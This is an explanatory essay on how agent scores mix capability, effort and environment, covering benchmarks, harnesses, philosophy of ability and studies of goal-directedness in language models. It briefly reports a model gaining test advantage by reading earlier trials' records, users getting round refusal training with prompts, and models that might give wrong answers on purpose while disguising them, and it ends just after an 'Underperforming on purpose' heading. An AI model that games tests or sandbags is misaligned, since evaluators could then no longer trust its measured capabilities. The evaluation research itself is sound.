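# Capability and environment: when performance reflects an agent's ability and when it reflects its constraints

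## Why does a score not show by itself what an agent can do?

People usually judge ability from results. Schools mark exams, biologists record whether a crow gets food out of a tube, and AI companies report what share of a set of programming problems their systems solved. They all want to learn about an *agent*, meaning whatever takes the actions being judged. The agent can be a person, an animal, or an AI model together with the software that lets it act. But the result also depends on the agent's *environment*, which is everything outside the agent that affects the result, including tools, time, memory, computing resources, rules, other agents and the scoring.

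*Performance* is what the agent did on a particular occasion, usually reported as a score. *Capability* is what the agent would reliably achieve if it tried, under stated conditions. *Propensity* is how likely the agent is to do something it can do; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes it as what the agent tends to do. A pianist who knows a Chopin nocturne by heart has the capability to play it. If she dislikes playing at parties, her propensity to play it there is low. If the host has no piano, nobody will hear the nocturne, however skilled and willing she is. In either case, a guest who doesn't hear her play learns almost nothing about how well she can play.

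In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of capability from philosophers, saying that a machine-learning system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for software, and philosophers disagree about how to analyse ability even in people. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, argues that most evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying the capability, so a higher score doesn't show which ability has improved.

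### What a benchmark measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. A model's outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators often run several trials per task.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an AI *model* as a learned function from a context, which may contain text, images or video, to an output. A model can produce the command to open a file, but another program, called the *harness*, has to run it. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the simplest harness is a loop that passes a prompt to the model, executes the action in the model's output, feeds the result back and repeats. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a controlled comparison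 on medical tasks, divides the harness's work into three procedures, which build the model's input, carry out its actions, and end the run. Many sources call the harness a *scaffold*. Some authors use that word only for the parts that engineers assemble beforehand, such as tool descriptions, but harnesses keep rebuilding those parts while they run, so the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

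The harness affects an agent's score. If it trims long documents or stops after too few steps, the model can fail a task it would otherwise have solved. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, on a set of software engineering tasks called SWE-bench Pro. The same model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Both figures are correct, but they describe two different agents. Published scores tend to appear under the model's name alone, and people use the same number to compare models, track progress in the field and decide what to deploy.

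Whether the harness belongs to the agent or to its environment depends on what one wants to know. A company choosing a finished coding product should count the harness as part of the agent, while a researcher comparing two models should treat it as part of the environment and hold it fixed, or at least report it.

### The ant on the beach

People were tempted to credit or blame agents for the effects of their surroundings long before AI benchmarks existed. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon (1969) describes an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its route is an irregular string of segments. Simon suggests that a friend who saw the sketch without a label might take it for the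 path of a slalom skier, or for a student's search for a proof in geometry. The ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there, so the complexity of the route comes from the beach rather than from a complicated plan.

Simon offered this as a hypothesis to test. One could build a small machine with a few rules (it climbs steep slopes at an angle and goes around obstacles it can't cross) and see whether its path resembles the ant's. If it does, simple rules and a complicated beach are enough to explain the behaviour, whatever goes on inside the ant's cells. He then proposed the same hypothesis for human thinking, with the large qualification that he counted a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Much of what people would normally call an expert's ability then counts as part of the environment. The parable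 therefore doesn't settle how much credit the agent deserves, because that depends partly on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment.

A simple path can also reflect the environment rather than the ant's ability. If the beach in the parable were perfectly flat, the ant would walk straight home, and an observer could not tell whether it could get over a dune.

Some thirty years before Simon's book, the psychologist Kurt Lewin expressed the general point as a formula, B = f(P, E), meaning that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. Lewin did not say what the function is, and he thought the relative importance of person and environment varies from case to case. But he insisted that the environment determines which actions are possible at all, and does not only help or hinder tendencies already fixed in the person. In one of his examples, an employee loses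 his job. His skills have not changed, but he can no longer give orders to the office boys or buy things for the firm, and he can now sleep late and snub his old employer. Read as an equation, the formula also shows why a score does not reveal ability by itself. A test supplies B, but the evaluator wants to know P, and many values of P fit the same B when E is unknown.

### Able, trying, permitted

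It helps to split Lewin's P into ability and effort. An agent succeeds at a task when it is able to do the task, it tries, and the environment permits it. A student who hands in a blank exam paper gets zero whether she didn't know the material, knew it but had stopped caring about the course, or was given a copy printed without the questions.

Several fields have arrived at roughly this list. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, credit the psychologist Fritz Heider with separating whether a person "can" reach a goal from whether the person is "trying". Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, point out that he also distinguished why somebody succeeded or failed from why they acted as they did, two questions that later researchers tended to conflate. As for the environment, Blumberg and Pringle (1982), in *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational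 Research*, argued that theories of job performance predicted poorly because they left out the opportunity to perform. The management writer Thomas Gilbert had claimed more bluntly in 1978 that the immediate cause of any deficient performance lies in the person's repertory of behaviour, in the environment that supports it, or in both (quoted in Nickols, 2019). Health researchers use a 2011 model called COM-B, described in *Ethical preparedness in health research and care*, in which a behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation.

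The agreement is mostly conceptual, and at least one study that measured the three factors found no significant effect of opportunity. *An Initial Test of a Theory of Individual Performance* compared 213 college students' grades with their answers to a questionnaire on their opportunity, capacity and willingness to perform. Capacity and willingness together predicted grades reasonably well. The study is weak evidence that opportunity doesn't matter, because college students probably work under fairly similar conditions. A factor that hardly varies within a group can't explain differences inside it, even if everyone in the group would fail without it. The result is still a reason not to blame the environment for every poor result.

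Researchers also disagree on how the factors combine. Tuuli (2012) sets out three models in *Competing models of how motivation, opportunity, and ability drive job performance*. Suppose a worker rates 0.9 out of 1 on ability, 0.9 on motivation and 0.1 on opportunity (invented numbers). A linear model, taken here as a plain average, gives 0.63. A multiplicative model gives 0.08. A constraining-factor model, in which the scarcest factor sets the result, gives 0.1. The average looks wrong for a task that one either passes or fails, because skill can't make up for a missing exam question.

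An agent can also work hard at a task and still fail because of a preference unrelated to its ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that likes red things and has to pick the pot with more money. The system is able to compare the amounts. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would do so.

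Propensity needs a different mathematical model from capability. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the chance changes. The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and more capability always helps. An agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little (a reckless investor and one too cautious to act both lose money), so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a curve that peaks in between. They then pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers had deliberately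 written easy questions, because other factors often hide the effect of a propensity on typical benchmarks. Their result therefore shows that propensities can cause failures, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

Success needs all three conditions, so a fair success shows that all three held. A failure shows only that at least one did not, without showing which. For example, a recording of the nocturne shows that the pianist could play it on that piano that evening, but if the pianist played nothing, we can't tell whether they could have.

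An agent can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage in some internal tests by looking through records left by earlier trials, and a success of that kind is weak evidence of the ability being tested. Luck can also produce a success, since someone who guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Even a fair success is limited evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not prove its absence. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). One fair success therefore shows that the agent could do that task in that environment at least once, but not that it can do so reliably, as the definition of capability requires.

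Repeated failures are evidence that an agent lacks an ability only to the extent that evaluators have ruled out other explanations. If a current model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, Anthropic's guide advises suspecting the task before the agent. Some of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it, so agents that followed the instructions did worse than those that ignored them. Answer formats can also cause misleading failures. A model that hasn't been trained to reply in the required form may fail a test of whether it can track another person's mistaken belief, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

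### An invented example with ten tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten programming tasks and it passes four. Two of the six failures happened because the test machine ran out of memory and killed the program. In the third, the agent refused because the task looked like an attempt to break into a computer. In the fourth, the agent gave a correct answer, but the grader rejected it. In the last two, the agent got the answer wrong.

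| What the evaluator counts | Tasks | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader accepted | 4 | 40% |
| The same, plus the correct answer it rejected | 5 | 50% |
| The same, plus the refused task, if the agent could have done it | 6 | 60% |
| The same, plus both memory failures, if more memory would have rescued them | 8 | 80% |

The record supports any of these figures, depending on the question and on facts the evaluator hasn't yet established. If the evaluator leaves out the refusal and the two memory failures, the agent has five correct answers out of seven, or 71%, but using that figure still means assuming the agent would have done about as well on the other three tasks. Even a thousand tasks with the same mix of failures would leave the same range, from 40% to 80%.

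Narrowing the range takes a separate check for each kind of failure. The rejected answer is the easiest to settle, since somebody who knows the subject can read it and correct the mark. For the memory failures, the evaluator can run both tasks again on a larger machine. Both failures have the same cause, so they are better treated as one finding about the machine than as two about the agent. The evaluator also has to decide whether the memory limit was part of the task. If customers will run the agent on machines of that size, a program that doesn't fit is a real failure, and an agent that used less memory might have passed. For the refusal, the evaluator can set a harmless task that needs the same steps. If the agent does it, the refusal probably reflected propensity. A customer who needs the original task done would still count the refusal as a failure, while somebody worried about misuse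 would count the task as something the agent can do.

Suppose the agent solves one of the two memory tasks on the larger machine, and also solves the harmless version of the task it refused. The evaluator can then report that the agent gave correct answers to 50% of the tasks as set, 60% with more memory, and probably 70% with more memory and no refusal. The agent might get one of its two wrong answers right on another try, so the share of tasks it can solve could be above the top of the original range. It could also be below the bottom if some of the four passes came from luck or leaked answers, which still needs checking.

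Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes together, we can't tell from the two scores alone how many of the 53 points came from the fixes and how many from the new harness.

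## What does it mean to say that an agent can do something?

Suppose the first of the two CORE-Bench harnesses made some tasks impossible, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed them only after Anthropic moved it to the second. Could the model do those tasks during the first run? It seems so, because the model didn't change between the runs. But it would have kept failing for as long as Anthropic left it in the first harness, which suggests that it couldn't. Better grading can't settle this question, because the answer depends on what "can" means, and philosophers have proposed several definitions.

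### Would the agent succeed if it tried?

The best-known definition is the *conditional analysis*: someone is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. David Hume came close to it in 1748, when he described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines, belonging to everyone "who is not a prisoner and in chains". The analysis works well in ordinary cases. A pianist who dislikes playing at parties is still able to play, because she would play if she tried, whereas someone who has never had a lesson would fail if she tried. According to *Abilities* (2010) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who reject the analysis have to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

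In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a counterexample to the view that a person can do something if they would do it if they chose to. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. There is nothing wrong with his hands, so he would take one if he chose to. But he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one.

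Some philosophers reply that Lehrer's man has the physical ability and lacks only the psychological one. That is true, but people ordinarily mean both when they say that somebody can do something. Donald Davidson traced the problem to the word "try", because a person may be unable to try. He proposed instead that an agent can do a thing intentionally if she would do it whenever her beliefs and desires gave her reason to. Lehrer's man can't form the desire, so the same problem arises. Christopher Peacocke added that the agent's trying must be a close possibility, one that we can't safely rule out. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives a counterexample in which the man's aversion comes and goes unpredictably. While it lasts, he can't take the sweet, even though he might easily have been free of it and tried.

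Matthew Mandelkern and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent can do something if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried that action, she would do the thing. This helps explain why a woman who dances well except when she tries to dance can still dance, because she may only need to try to follow the music. But the proposal needs an account of "practically available", and they don't offer one. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can't open it, although she is physically able to dial each number in the sequence that would open it. To say that dialing this sequence isn't practically available to her, we seem to need to know already what she is able to do.

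J. L. Austin's example of a missed putt illustrates the opposite problem. A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, yet she presumably had the ability. Defenders of the conditional analysis can reply that it covers only whether she was in a position to hole that putt on that occasion. Romy Jaster's "success view" (2020), in simplified form, is that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. A golfer who would hole 95 out of 100 such putts still has the ability when she misses one.

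The same approach handles lucky successes. Anthony Kenny (1975) described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and can't repeat it. Kenny used the case against the theory that ability is a kind of possibility, since the hit must have been possible but the player lacks the ability. The case is also a problem for the simple conditional analysis, because on that one throw the player tried and succeeded. On Jaster's view, he doesn't have the ability if he would hit the bull once in 5,000 throws.

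Judging what an agent can do by how often it succeeds still requires deciding what success rate is high enough and which situations are relevant. A baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten is very good, but a surgeon who succeeds that rarely shouldn't be operating. Missed putts in a gale probably shouldn't count against a golfer, unless she plays on a windy coast. Anyone who defines capability as what an agent would reliably achieve under stated conditions has to specify both the success rate and the conditions before applying the definition.

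### A pianist without a piano

Suppose a pianist is stuck in an airport that has no piano. Philosophers would say that she has the *general ability* to play a Chopin nocturne if she has learned it and plays it well when she has an instrument. She lacks the *specific ability*, which requires everything she needs for playing it to be in place now. Two travellers who agree on every fact about her and the airport may still disagree about whether she can play it, because one means the general ability and the other means the specific ability.

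Many disputes about constrained agents are of this kind. If the first harness blocked some of the CORE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the general ability to do them but lacked the specific ability. If an evaluator writes only that the model "could not" do them, readers may wrongly conclude that it would also fail in another harness.

The distinction doesn't settle every dispute, such as whether the pianist loses her general ability if she breaks her wrist. Kadri Vihvelin separates *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, from *wide* ones, which also depend on her surroundings. The injured pianist lacks even the narrow ability, but Vihvelin would allow that she still has the general one, since she has the narrow ability at most other times. General abilities also differ in range. A pianist who can play only on her own piano in an empty room has what Simon Kittle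 calls a *local* ability. It is true that she can play the nocturne, but saying so would mislead someone who wanted to book her for a concert.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has an ability if something always blocks it. Michael Fara treats ability as a disposition, like fragility. A glass stuffed with packing material may not break when struck, but it is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packing *masks* its fragility. On Fara's view, an agent has an ability if she is disposed to do the thing when she tries, even if something would get in the way. Randolph Clarke objects that if an obstacle outside her control would always stop her, it isn't up to her whether she uses her capacity, and in an ordinary sense she is unable to act. Clarke has a point about specific ability, but his objection doesn't count against Fara's view as an account of general ability. However,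 Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that views like Fara's inherit several problems from the conditional analysis.

### Sen's capabilities include the circumstances

The stranded pianist lacks what the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a *capability*, the effective freedom to achieve something. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. The two may be equally undernourished, but the one who is fasting could eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that Sen therefore wants to evaluate both people's capabilities and what they actually achieve, which he calls their *functionings*.

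Effective freedom requires more than permission. *The Capability Approach* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Another person lives close to a polling station in a society that doesn't let women vote. Neither has the capability to vote in Sen's sense, though both may be able to mark a ballot paper. A third person who could vote but stays at home has the capability but not the functioning, which is voting itself.

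Supplying resources doesn't guarantee a capability either. What a person can do with a resource depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which Sen's followers call *conversion factors*. A bicycle lets someone get around if she knows how to ride, the roads are fit for it and her neighbours tolerate it. Sen's own example, from a 1979 lecture, is of two people who have the same resources but unequal opportunities because one is disabled. The disabled person may have to spend much of her money on a wheelchair, and can then go only where the wheelchair can go.

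Sen includes a person's circumstances in the meaning of "capability" because he wants to judge how well people's lives are going and how societies should be arranged. For that purpose, a skill that someone never gets to use is worth little. But a person deciding whether to buy the pianist a piano needs to know what she could do with one.

### What trying means for a language model

In AI, "capability" usually means something like general ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to make that idea testable. They use "model" to mean the mathematical function at the core of a language model, which takes a list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. They treat everything around this function as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for picking a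 token from the scores and any filter on the output. A model in this sense is narrower than an agent, which includes the harness. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between model and background as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model.

Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field assume that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some background conditions. This rightly allows that a model may be able to do a task even if it fails because of a bad prompt, but it also counts coincidental success as ability. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer without doing any addition. They also imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised these particular vases, or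 he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn.

They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which, across many questions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as being directed at X. Being "directed at X" stands in for trying, and they take no position on whether a model really wants or intends anything.

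They test for this by changing the question and seeing what happens to the answer. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 fails the first check, and a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second. The answer needn't be correct, so the test can identify failed attempts as well as successful ones.

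The two checks are weaker than the definition, because a model that multiplied the numbers instead of adding them would pass both. It would answer 782, change its answer when 23 became 24, and give the same answer when the question was reworded. To tell multiplying from adding, an evaluator could ask for 22 + 35, which leaves the sum at 57 but lowers the product to 770. Harding and Sharadin accept the general point and say that evaluators must look for changes on which the rival explanations predict different answers. Researchers did this in 2019 with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that it relied on shortcuts such as counting shared words, so they wrote examples on which those shortcuts gave wrong answers, and its performance fell.

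For some tasks the test is hard to apply. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. A model that gives wrong answers on purpose could also vary them with the question, which would make them look like honest attempts. Harding and Sharadin expect that evaluators may have to examine the computation inside the model in such cases.

"Reliably" rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by chance, but it would have hardly any abilities. They set no general threshold for reliability because the right one depends on the task. For example, a model that produces hate speech in even one situation may be a concern.

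Put together, these ideas give a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and prepare many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every question under each set.
4. Discard the outputs that weren't attempts, using a test chosen in advance.
5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set, it reliably succeeds on the attempts that remain.

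Suppose we give a model 100 addition questions. With a bare prompt, it attempts 40 and gets 38 right. With a prompt that includes worked examples, it attempts 90 and gets 81 right. An ordinary benchmark would report 38% and 81%. The model's scores on the questions it attempted are 95% and 90%, so it looks able to add under either prompt. The second result is still much better evidence that it can add, because the 40 questions it attempted under the bare prompt may have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin themselves warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts.

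The example also fits their account of why prompts matter. They suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task. Asking a model to reason step by step, however, makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the task.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do something if there are suitable conditions in which it succeeds, but evaluators can try only a few of the possible prompts and settings. A verdict of "not able" therefore means that nobody has yet found such conditions.

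### Models that refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often by adjusting them to produce answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and has little effect on its chance of success when it tries. They point out that the training changes the model relatively little, that a little further training easily undoes it, and that users can often get round it with the right prompt.

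If the training worked perfectly, the model would resemble Lehrer's man. It would never attempt the harmful task, though perhaps it would succeed if it did. Harding and Sharadin think we would then want to say that the model had lost the ability, but their definition doesn't imply this. They suggest adopting the amendment from Mandelkern and his colleagues if necessary, and measuring an action's availability to a text-only model by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. This also gives a sensible answer about the safe. A model could in principle output any combination, but if it doesn't know the right one, the probability that it will output it is tiny.

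Unlike perfect training, a filter that blocked every harmful output would leave the model's general ability intact and only mask it, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter could still get the harmful output.

### Comparing two models fairly

Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompt can favour one model over another, for the same reason that equal resources don't give Sen's two people equal opportunities. Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of problems with a short prompt and 82% with a long one, while model B solves 60% and 90%. A leads by 20 points when both get the short prompt, but B leads by 8 when each gets the prompt that suits it best.

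Harding and Sharadin recommend the second comparison. They require that the model be attempting the task, which prevents an evaluator from using a "best" prompt that contains the answers. But the comparison can still be unfair if the evaluator searches harder for good prompts for one model than for another. A developer that spends a month improving the prompts for its own model and an afternoon on its rival's will probably find that its own model is better.

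There is also a case for using the same prompt. HELM, a 2022 framework for comparing language models, deliberately avoided tailoring prompts to each model because it treated prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin answer that what users can do with a model is different from what the model can do. They are right, but a company whose staff will type short prompts should care more about what its staff can do with the model, and should probably buy model A.

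### One model before and after it goes online

All these distinctions matter in practice when someone gives a model a new tool. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses the concept of an *affordance* to deal with such changes. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word for the actions that things make possible, such as eating an apple or walking a trail. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system's environment gives it, such as internet access.

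They distinguish three sets of capabilities. *Absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours the system could exhibit, whether or not it currently has the affordances they need. *Contextual capabilities* are those it could exhibit now, with the affordances it has. *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and whatever else the system could do after using them to gain more affordances.

Suppose a model can edit files, run commands and send messages to its user, but has no internet access. Its user asks for a company's current share price. The developer then connects the model to the internet and changes nothing else.

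| Sense | Before the connection | After the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | It can look up the price | It can look up the price |
| Contextual | It can't | It can |
| Reachable | It can if, for example, the user would connect it on request | It can, and it may also be able to do things that need a further step, such as renting a larger computer |

The connection adds no skill to the model, but it can greatly change what the model can do that afternoon. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine proposals to change a system's affordances. An audit that covered only new models would miss the change shown in the table.

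Absolute and contextual capabilities correspond roughly to general and specific abilities. For absolute capabilities, as for Harding and Sharadin's best conditions, somebody has to decide how generous the imagined affordances may be. If they included a link to a much stronger model, almost any system could do almost anything by passing the question on. Reachable capabilities are harder to measure because they depend on chains of steps and on how other people respond. For example, a capability may be reachable with a user who would connect the model but not with one who would refuse.

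### How one result bears on each sense

Suppose evaluators ask the offline model for current share prices 20 times and it never answers correctly. A customer planning to use it offline is asking about specific ability, or contextual capability, and has a nearly complete answer. A developer deciding whether to connect it is asking about general ability, or absolute capability, and has learned almost nothing. The developer should connect it in a controlled setting and run the test again.

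Someone responsible for security will care about what the model could reach, and will want to read the records of the 20 trials to see whether it looked for a way online or asked anyone to connect it, and whether anyone was there to answer. If the test had no user to ask, the 20 failures are weak evidence about what the model could reach in a product with a million users. A researcher following Harding and Sharadin would first check whether the answers were attempts. If the model replied each time that it had no access to current prices, the researcher would discard all 20 outputs and could not calculate a success rate.

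If the connected model then finds the right price in 19 of 20 trials, and the evaluators have ruled out coincidence, the result supports the claim that it can do the task in all of these senses. This holds only for the connected version, because whether the offline version could reach the same result still depends on whether it has a way to get online.

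## How can we tell an agent that cannot from one that does not try?

A supermarket can measure how fast a cashier works by timing her for a few minutes while she does her best, or by looking up how many items she scans on ordinary shifts. The psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two methods in 1988. They recorded the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of entries she cancelled on ordinary shifts, and measured her speed and accuracy in several timed sessions. The two sets of results were only weakly related, so the timed sessions would have been a poor guide to who worked fastest on a normal day.

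Psychologists call what someone does in a timed session *maximum performance* and what she does day to day *typical performance*. Sackett and his colleagues proposed three conditions for maximum performance: the person knows someone is watching, has been told to do her best, and has to keep it up only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, so differences between people should come mostly from ability. On an ordinary shift, motivation matters as well. Klehe and Anderson (2007) found roughly this pattern, with maximum performance related to knowledge of the job and typical performance related to persistence and confidence. Studies of personality have given less consistent results. Some of the mismatch among the cashiers may also be noise, because a few short sessions are a small sample of a person's work.

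Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand. He estimated that he could make 7 of 10 basketball free throws when he concentrated. If he once made 10 in a row, he would have been lucky, so 10 wouldn't be his maximum. Maximum performance in this sense is close to capability, which also requires an agent to succeed reliably when it tries.

Evaluators who test an AI model's capabilities want to measure its maximum performance. They can easily tell the model to do its best and keep the test short. These conditions usually get full effort from a cashier, but it is much less clear that they get it from a model.

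### Refusals and misunderstandings

At least four things can make a model fail a task it is able to do. Its developer may have trained it to refuse, it may misunderstand what the user wants, it may pursue the goal weakly, or it may underperform on purpose. Refusals are usually the easiest to spot, because the model writes that it won't do the task.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For version 4.0, its maintainers gave agents enough time and memory that limits on them rarely decided the result. The remaining errors were largely refusals and outputs that exceeded the model's length limit. "Errors" here presumably means runs that broke off, so refusals may not be a large share of all failures. The maintainers also removed two tasks because of refusals.

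Misunderstandings are harder to recognise. An agent that fails a badly specified task may have done exactly what it took the instructions to mean. The Terminal-Bench maintainers fixed 19 tasks in the same update, some because they were misspecified.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more ambiguous case, in which a language model had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The prompt had explained what the key was for, so the model may have thought that collecting it was part of the task, or the key may have distracted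 it. An evaluator could test this by telling the model that the key is useless. If the detours then stopped, misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation.

### How fully does a model use its abilities?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A low score on a task doesn't show low goal-directedness, because the model may lack an ability the task requires. To measure goal-directedness, the researchers test the component abilities separately, predict what the model would achieve by using them fully, and compare that prediction with what it achieves.

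In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any of them as often as it likes. Each measurement contains a random error, which for a 10 cm block is typically about a centimetre. Averaging 16 measurements would cut that to about a quarter of a centimetre. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many runs.
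2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, add errors drawn at random from step 1, and pick the two blocks that now look tallest. Their true combined height is a prediction of what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it did in step 1.
3. Work out the height of a tower made from two blocks chosen at random.
4. See where the model's actual tower falls between the random one and the predicted one.

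The researchers average the results of 10,000 simulations. Goal-directedness is (A − R)/(F − R), where A is the average height of the model's actual towers, R is the average for random choice, and F is the predicted average if the model uses its abilities fully. A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that uses its abilities fully scores 1.

With five blocks, choosing at random gives an average of 15 cm, and someone who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that F is 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures less well and has an F of 16 cm would score 1 if its towers also averaged 16 cm, because it would have done as well as its ability allowed.

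The other three tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with unknown block heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements,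 but took none.

A model's goal-directedness score could differ from its success at the task. No model planned and built two towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model.

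The researchers also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed worse than its measuring ability predicted. So, at least for that model, an instruction to try hard doesn't guarantee maximum performance.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. If it is just as careless when it estimates a single height, F will be too low and the model will look fully goal-directed. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, but in three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case taking too few measurements might reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of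 effort. The study also left out models trained to reason at length, because they often made up the environment's responses. Its scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but evaluators can test those models with the same method.

Arghal and colleagues also examined how the model represents its situation. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks careless on the real grid may therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map, and more effort wouldn't necessarily correct it.

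### Underperforming on purpose

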